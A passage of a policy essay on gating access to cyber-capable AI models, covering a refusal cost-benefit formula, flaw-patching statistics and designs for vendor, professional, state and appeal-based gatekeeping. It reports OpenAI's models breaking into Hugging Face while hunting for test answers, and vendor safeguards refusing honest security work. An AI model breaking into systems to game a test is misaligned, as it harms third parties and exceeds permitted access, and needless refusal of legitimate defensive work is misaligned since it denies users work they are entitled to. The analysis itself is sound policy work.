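Criminals can use any model they can download, while honest security workers may have less choice, because an employer or client can forbid a Chinese model and a small organisation may lack the computers or staff to run an open model. But when an organisation does run an open model privately, no vendor sees its data, which suits some defenders very well.

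Vendors' safeguards also block honest security work, so *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, advises organisations to record how often models refuse their requests and plan accordingly. Some defenders have turned to open models. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

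Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at the security company Aisle, argued in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions hurt security teams much more than attackers. Baloo accepted that restrictions could slow the spread of attack skills and raise attackers' costs, but thought small companies and public bodies would lose most because they can't hire specialists to make up for a missing tool. Baloo gave no figures, and the claim is much more plausible when good substitutes exist.

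### A simple model of refusal

Both sides of this dispute fit into one formula:

Net benefit = A(1 − a) − D(1 − d)

A is the harm that attackers who are refused access would have attempted with the restricted model, and a is the share of it they can still attempt using substitutes. D is the defensive value that honest users who are refused access would have got from the model, and d is the share they recover from substitutes. The first term is therefore the harm that a restriction prevents, and the second is the defensive value it prevents.

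The figures in this table are invented. They could stand for millions of dollars a month.

| Situation | A | a | D | d | Harm prevented | Defence lost | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open models are weak | 80 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.2 | 56 | 16 | 40 |
| Open models improve, but company rules still bind honest users | 80 | 0.81 | 20 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 16 | −0.8 |
| Honest users may use the better open models too | 80 | 0.81 | 20 | 0.81 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 11.4 |
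| The vendor refuses only half as much honest work | 80 | 0.81 | 10 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 8 | 7.2 |

The restriction goes from clearly useful to slightly harmful even though the vendor vets its customers as well as before. With these figures, it stops being worthwhile once attackers can recover 80 per cent of what they lost. The last two rows show that a restriction can keep some value after that point if honest users get better substitutes or if the vendor wrongly refuses fewer of them. A vendor can approve honest applicants faster even though it can't stop a rival's open model from improving.

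Time matters as much as the size of the monthly benefit. Suppose the open models improve after five months. The restriction has been worth 200 by then and adds almost nothing afterwards. Attackers whom the vendor refused can now attempt 64.8 of harm a month with the open model. If defenders have meanwhile repaired a quarter of the flaws those attackers would have used, the harm falls by 16.2 a month, and this reduction continues after the restriction stops working. If defenders have repaired nothing, most of the attacks begin five months late. Only the extra repairs count in the restriction's favour, because defenders would also have repaired flaws if the vendor had released the model to everyone at once.

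### How quickly people repair the flaws

Anthropic's scans of open-source software are the best public evidence on repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

Most of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people can't check the findings as fast as its models produce them. On 2 November the company's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Only 1,368 of the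 6,376 had been examined since 26 August. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, drew attention to a much worse figure. Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Comparing that number with all 37,966 findings is unfair to the maintainers, who had never heard about most of them. The ledger also seems to miss many repairs. In September, it showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's dashboard reported 421, as Garrity found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal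 Security Issues* (2026). Even by this more favourable count, maintainers had patched only about one flaw in eight.

Some of the unpatched flaws are less serious than Anthropic's model, Claude, rated them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. Each mistaken report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

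Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteer projects do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers using an ordinary Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The months of delay that restriction provides therefore help a company with its own engineers far more than they help a volunteer project, even when the company depends on the volunteers' software.

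Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to work out the flaw. In another Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to do this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Someone could have lost files from their computer just by visiting a malicious website. A flaw therefore isn't safely repaired until users have installed the update.

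Software companies usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. The company made the change because other people using AI are increasingly likely to find the same flaws (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). A 30-day limit is reasonable for a maintainer who needs two weeks to write a patch, but if a maintainer has dozens of reports waiting, attackers could learn about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

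### Deterrence, theft and rare disasters

The formula leaves out people who never apply. A criminal who knows that a vendor checks identities and keeps records may not risk asking for access, so counting only refusals would understate the harm prevented. The formula also leaves out attackers whom the vendor approves by mistake.

Theft could suddenly end a restriction's value. If criminals stole a restricted model's files and shared them widely, a would rise to nearly 1, while most honest users would still refuse to use the stolen copy. With the invented figures, the net benefit would fall to about −16. The further a model is ahead of open ones, the more good restricting it does, but the more it is worth stealing.

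The formula also omits harm that the vendor itself causes, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Schneier explains in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI's models broke in while looking for the answers to a test, and that OpenAI was running them without safety filters.

The most serious omission from the calculation is rare catastrophes, because a small chance of enormous harm can outweigh everything else. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each month there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does 50,000 of harm and is possible only with the restricted model. Preventing such attacks would avoid 50 of harm a month on average, which would change the −0.8 in the table to 49.2.

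Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the danger was ever that large. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he quotes his earlier post, which argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's files had become public in April. His reason was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures then led people to speak of a "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it.

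A quiet month or two is decent evidence against constant chaos but almost no evidence against rare disasters. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a month, two months would pass without one 98 per cent of the time. The worst attacks probably also need abilities that open models still lack. Restricting the strongest models could therefore remain worthwhile long after open models have made it pointless to restrict routine searches for flaws.

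## The arguments for vendors, professional bodies and public authorities

As long as restricting the strongest models does some good, someone has to decide who gets them. Companies, researchers and think tanks have argued publicly since April 2026 about who that should be. Many have defended vendors or governments, but very few have argued for professional bodies.

### Vendors

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) is the fullest defence of vendor control. OpenAI argues that the risk of a hacking model depends on who uses it and how, as well as on what the model can do. A vendor can check a customer's identity and then monitor what the customer does. OpenAI may therefore withhold its more permissive models from customers whose use it can't see, such as those who reach them through another company's platform. It wants clear, objective criteria for access that software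 can increasingly apply, and doubts that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Vendors can also move quickly. Anthropic began giving defenders Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing eight weeks before President Trump signed his order on advanced AI. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, told Platformer (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that the project was "really necessary" because open-weight models would be equally good at finding flaws in about six months. His estimate was roughly right. BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, wants governments to support this kind of phased release so that trusted defenders can repair critical flaws before the public gets a model. Microsoft, a BSA member, was one of Glasswing's launch partners.

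In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) give a more principled reason to put responsibility on vendors. They argue that offensive capability comes from a whole system, including the software around the model, and that whoever controls that system and can foresee what it will do should have to assess it. When people use a model through the vendor's own product, the vendor has this duty. But a security company that builds its own attack software around the model also controls much of the system, so it should share the duty.

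Vendor control leaves everyone else dependent on what *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calls a vendor's "private allocation decisions". Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complain that Anthropic's first list included no union or civil society group, and that the companies on it stood to profit from unchecked AI development. In the commentary *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new*, the free-market think tank R Street says both Anthropic and OpenAI favoured large, well-known companies. Such companies can also best afford lawyers and lobbyists to help them get access.

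Vendors can partly justify their place on the list because large companies write the software that everyone else uses, so a repair at Apple or Microsoft protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, concede this even though they want the government to take the lead. Unions don't maintain such software, so Scorah and Petras have a stronger case for giving unions a say in the criteria than for giving them a place on the list. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI also planned to reach smaller infrastructure operators through intermediaries, though the intermediaries would then have to do some of the supervising.

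Vendors are much less convincing about profit and appeals. They can argue that a refused customer is free to try a competitor, but a refused criminal can do the same, which rewards the vendor that asks the fewest questions. A vendor could set up an outside appeal panel without waiting for a law.

### Professional bodies

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for a professional body to control access to AI models. The best argument for such a body is that it could require professional training before any vendor relaxed its safeguards. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that penetration testers typically trained for years and learned the profession's ethics along the way. Someone who asks a model to write an exploit skips that training, and may not be able to tell whether the code will do something unintended.

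A professional body could also discipline people across the whole market. If Anthropic bans a tester for attacking a network without permission, the tester can apply to OpenAI the next day, and OpenAI may never learn about the ban. If every vendor required membership of the same body, expulsion would end the tester's access to all of them.

The nuclear industry provides the closest thing to a worked example. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber-insurance company Cowbell, suggests copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect one another's plants. Under Gupta's proposal, AI companies would contribute money, staff and technical resources, and the government would provide regulatory authority.

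The comparison works fairly well for supervising AI companies. Nuclear operators policed each other because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants, and a disaster at one AI company might similarly hurt its rivals. Gupta is also right to want a government to back the body. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. But electricity companies seldom competed for the same customers, so they could share their mistakes more freely than OpenAI and Anthropic can. INPO inspects the companies that run reactors and has no say over who buys the electricity. A similar body could check the precautions an AI company takes during its own tests, but INPO's experience is little help in choosing which testers to trust.

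A professional body that could end a tester's career would also have a lot of power over its members' competitors, as North Carolina's dental board did over teeth whiteners. Many people who are good at finding flaws taught themselves and have no certificate. A professional body can't search a suspect's computer or force a vendor to hand over its logs. Training doesn't guarantee good conduct either, as the ransomware guilty pleas of December 2025 showed.

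Supporters could fix the entry rules fairly easily. They could let people qualify through published discoveries (as Anthropic does), let anyone take the exam without buying a course, and give outsiders a majority on the committee that hears complaints. Investigation is harder to fix. Vendors could agree by contract to share the relevant logs, but only a law could compel a vendor that refused.

### Public authorities

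Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make the most detailed case for government leadership, in a memo for the think tank IAPS. They argue that AI companies design their programmes without seeing the whole threat. Officials can see classified intelligence about attackers and know which systems support other important ones. A company working from public information could easily overlook a small contractor whose software runs in a dozen agencies. The government also owns a lot of custom software that nobody else can repair.

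Under Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's plan, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council would lead a task force that includes the intelligence agencies. Each federal agency would identify which of its work would benefit most from advanced models. Officials would then negotiate agreements with AI companies to preserve access to current and future models for priority agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. The memo is also good on what happens after access. Hospitals and utilities run all day and can't install every software patch, so Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to help them work out which flaws matter. They also want the agreements to cover cheaper models, because Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones.

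Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are only a start, and that real security needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. OpenAI has moved partway towards this view. In June it objected to officials approving its customers one by one, but in October it urged governments to require AI developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. It seems to want the government to set rules for the whole industry and leave decisions about individual customers to the vendor.

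There is also a democratic argument, because deciding which hospitals or countries count as trustworthy defenders is partly a political choice. An American company will naturally think first of the systems its American customers use, and the people it leaves out can't vote out its executives.

Foreigners can't vote out American officials either, and officials have other faults as gatekeepers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*) that the vague criteria in Trump's order gave the executive so much discretion that it could use the order as a weapon against companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI warns that countries that fear being cut off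 will rely more on Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so an American restriction that pushes allies towards such models would defeat much of its purpose.

Gupta also doubted that any agency had enough expert staff to evaluate models as fast as companies produce them. A government can forbid something quickly, as the June directive showed, but approving thousands of applicants takes staff and settled criteria. A government without them will probably restrict too much.

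Supporters of public control can reply that most of these faults come from how the Trump administration exercised it. The administration could have published its criteria, set deadlines and let a court review refusals. In May a commentary in Lawfare advised the government to watch and learn before adopting strict rules. That was sensible advice, but officials then began restricting models without any rules, and outsiders could learn little from the decisions because officials didn't publish their reasons.

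### Objections to having a gatekeeper at all

R Street thinks small organisations lose whether a company or a regulator draws up the list, and would let the market decide. It argues that a bank would have the advantage over an attacker with the same model, because the bank can scan its own source code and permanently repair what it finds, while the attacker can only exploit flaws that remain. R Street cites a test by the security company Aisle as evidence that attackers already have comparable tools. All eight open models in the test detected a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had made famous.

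The bank example holds for a bank with plenty of engineers, but not for a volunteer project with a long queue of reports. The Aisle test is also weaker than it looks, because Aisle gave the models the relevant code. Finding the flaw there is far easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

Jaya Baloo, the Aisle executive who opposes AI restrictions, told Help Net Security that they might mainly delay defenders, as the encryption controls of the 1990s had. Those controls left ordinary users with weak security. But strong encryption can't break into anyone's computer, so governments have a better reason to restrict a model that writes exploits.

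Baloo's other comparison, to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, is more useful. American agencies use this process to decide whether society gains more if they disclose a software flaw they have discovered or keep it secret for their own use. Baloo wants policymakers to ask similarly whether an AI model's benefit to defence outweighs its help to attackers. That is the right question, but the process would be a poor template because it deals with one flaw at a time, while a model can find thousands, and because some participating agencies want to use the flaws themselves.

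### Shared standards and outside credentials

Several proposals divide the work between different kinds of gatekeeper. RUSI wants AI companies and governments to agree on shared, published standards for access. Vendors would still vet their own customers, but a label such as "trusted partner" would have a defined meaning. RUSI would borrow principles from computer security, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. It asks whether the 30-day government preview in Trump's order is the minimum a review requires or "simply the period that proved negotiable".

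RUSI admits that standards bodies are often slow. It proposes agreeing first on a common vocabulary, minimum disclosure and published criteria, and leaving formal standards for later. It names several groups that could do this, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, but gives none of them the power to inspect a vendor or overturn a refusal. Its taskforce has worked out access rules in more detail, but that paper (RUSI, 2026) covers outside evaluators who test models, not the defenders who use them. A shared standard may achieve little without inspection, as the 2024 test of DNA suppliers showed.

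Independent credentialing would move vetting from the vendor to an outside body, as *Know Your Scientist* proposes for biological AI. For security work, a body such as CREST could examine testers, check their records and issue a credential that every vendor would have to accept, much as European carmakers must accept a SERMI certificate.

The comparison with cars works well for vetting, because locksmiths and testers both need something sensitive from a company that may compete with them. It works less well once access has been granted, because a key code opens only one car, while someone could use a tester's account to attack thousands of networks in a night. A vendor would therefore have to keep the power to suspend an account immediately, and someone else would decide later whether the suspension was justified.

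### Private verifiers under state supervision

American states have concentrated on private firms that inspect AI models and their makers. California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations". A state agency will direct the framework, and the verifiers must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) gives 2028 as the date for certifying them.

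An earlier version was more specific about who would set the standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a new commission would have written one set for compliance with California law and a higher set for systems that substantially exceeded the law's requirements. The commission would also have written procedures for suspending auditors.

A companion California law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year. A Virginia bill would have put the state's chief information officer in charge of licensing verifiers, but the version that became law only ordered a feasibility study, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

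These laws address whether a model is safe and do not decide which customers may use it. Verifiers could still be useful for access decisions if a state had them test how a vendor vets customers. They could submit false applications, as GAO did with radioactive materials, and re-examine a sample of refusals.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms. The comparison is useful partly as a warning, because companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, and in 2002 Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight board. AI evaluators already have a similar problem. When the non-profit evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, it used $400,000 worth of model tokens, which Stan reports OpenAI paid for. METR may have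 been fair, but few evaluators could afford such an inquiry without the company's help.

AI evaluators also lack the long-established rules that accountants have for judging a set of accounts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, though the organisation still thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest. Non-financial ties also make people suspicious. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many supporters in AI safety.

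### Published criteria and a right of appeal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping Trump's order but dividing the work among several bodies. The director of the NSA currently both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside is there to catch mistakes. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would assess the models, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and the cyberdefence agency CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs.

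The research centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they avoid METR's difficulty. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They would probably be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking.

The proposal copies its division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials then authorise it. That is a good precedent for testing models but a weaker one for choosing trusted partners, because FedRAMP covers only which services the government may use, not who else may buy them.

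Anthropic said in June that it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases under a fair statute, but that power would not help customers refused by a vendor. Nobody appears to have published a complete design that gives refused users both statutory criteria and an appeal. The last row of the table outlines one, using parts of the explosives system, and the credentialing row adapts *Know Your Scientist* and SERMI to security work. In every row the vendor manages day-to-day access, because only the company hosting a model can switch off an account immediately.

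| Design | Sets criteria | Vets users | Runs access | Audits | Hears appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor programmes today | Vendor | Vendor, with hired identity checkers | Vendor | Vendor | Nobody outside the vendor |
| Shared standards (RUSI) | Companies and governments together | Vendor | Vendor | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Independent credentialing (sketch) | Professional body | Professional body | Vendor | Professional body for conduct, vendor for use | Panel with a majority of outsiders |
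| State-supervised verifiers (California) | State agency, for verifiers | Vendor | Vendor | Private verifiers, for models | Nobody, for refused users |
| Negotiated federal access (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) | Federal task force | Federal agencies choose priorities | Vendor | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Published federal criteria (Federation of American Scientists) | NIST | Government and vendor | Vendor | Federal research centres, for models | No right under Trump's order |
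| Statute with appeal (sketch) | Legislature and agency | Agency or approved checker | Vendor | Independent public inspector | Tribunal, then court |

A tribunal would need to decide an appeal over access to a hacking model within days or weeks, much faster than an appeal over dynamite. Dynamite is still useful when a court case ends, but open-weight models may match a restricted model within months, so an applicant who won a slow appeal could get access to a model that was already out of date.

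Some refusals would also rest on secret intelligence. In such cases, British immigration tribunals appoint security-cleared lawyers, who read the secret evidence and argue on the person's behalf but generally can't discuss it with that person afterwards. Many lawyers dislike the arrangement because it is hard to rebut an accusation without asking the accused about it. It would still be better than no hearing for a company that an official has quietly left off a list.
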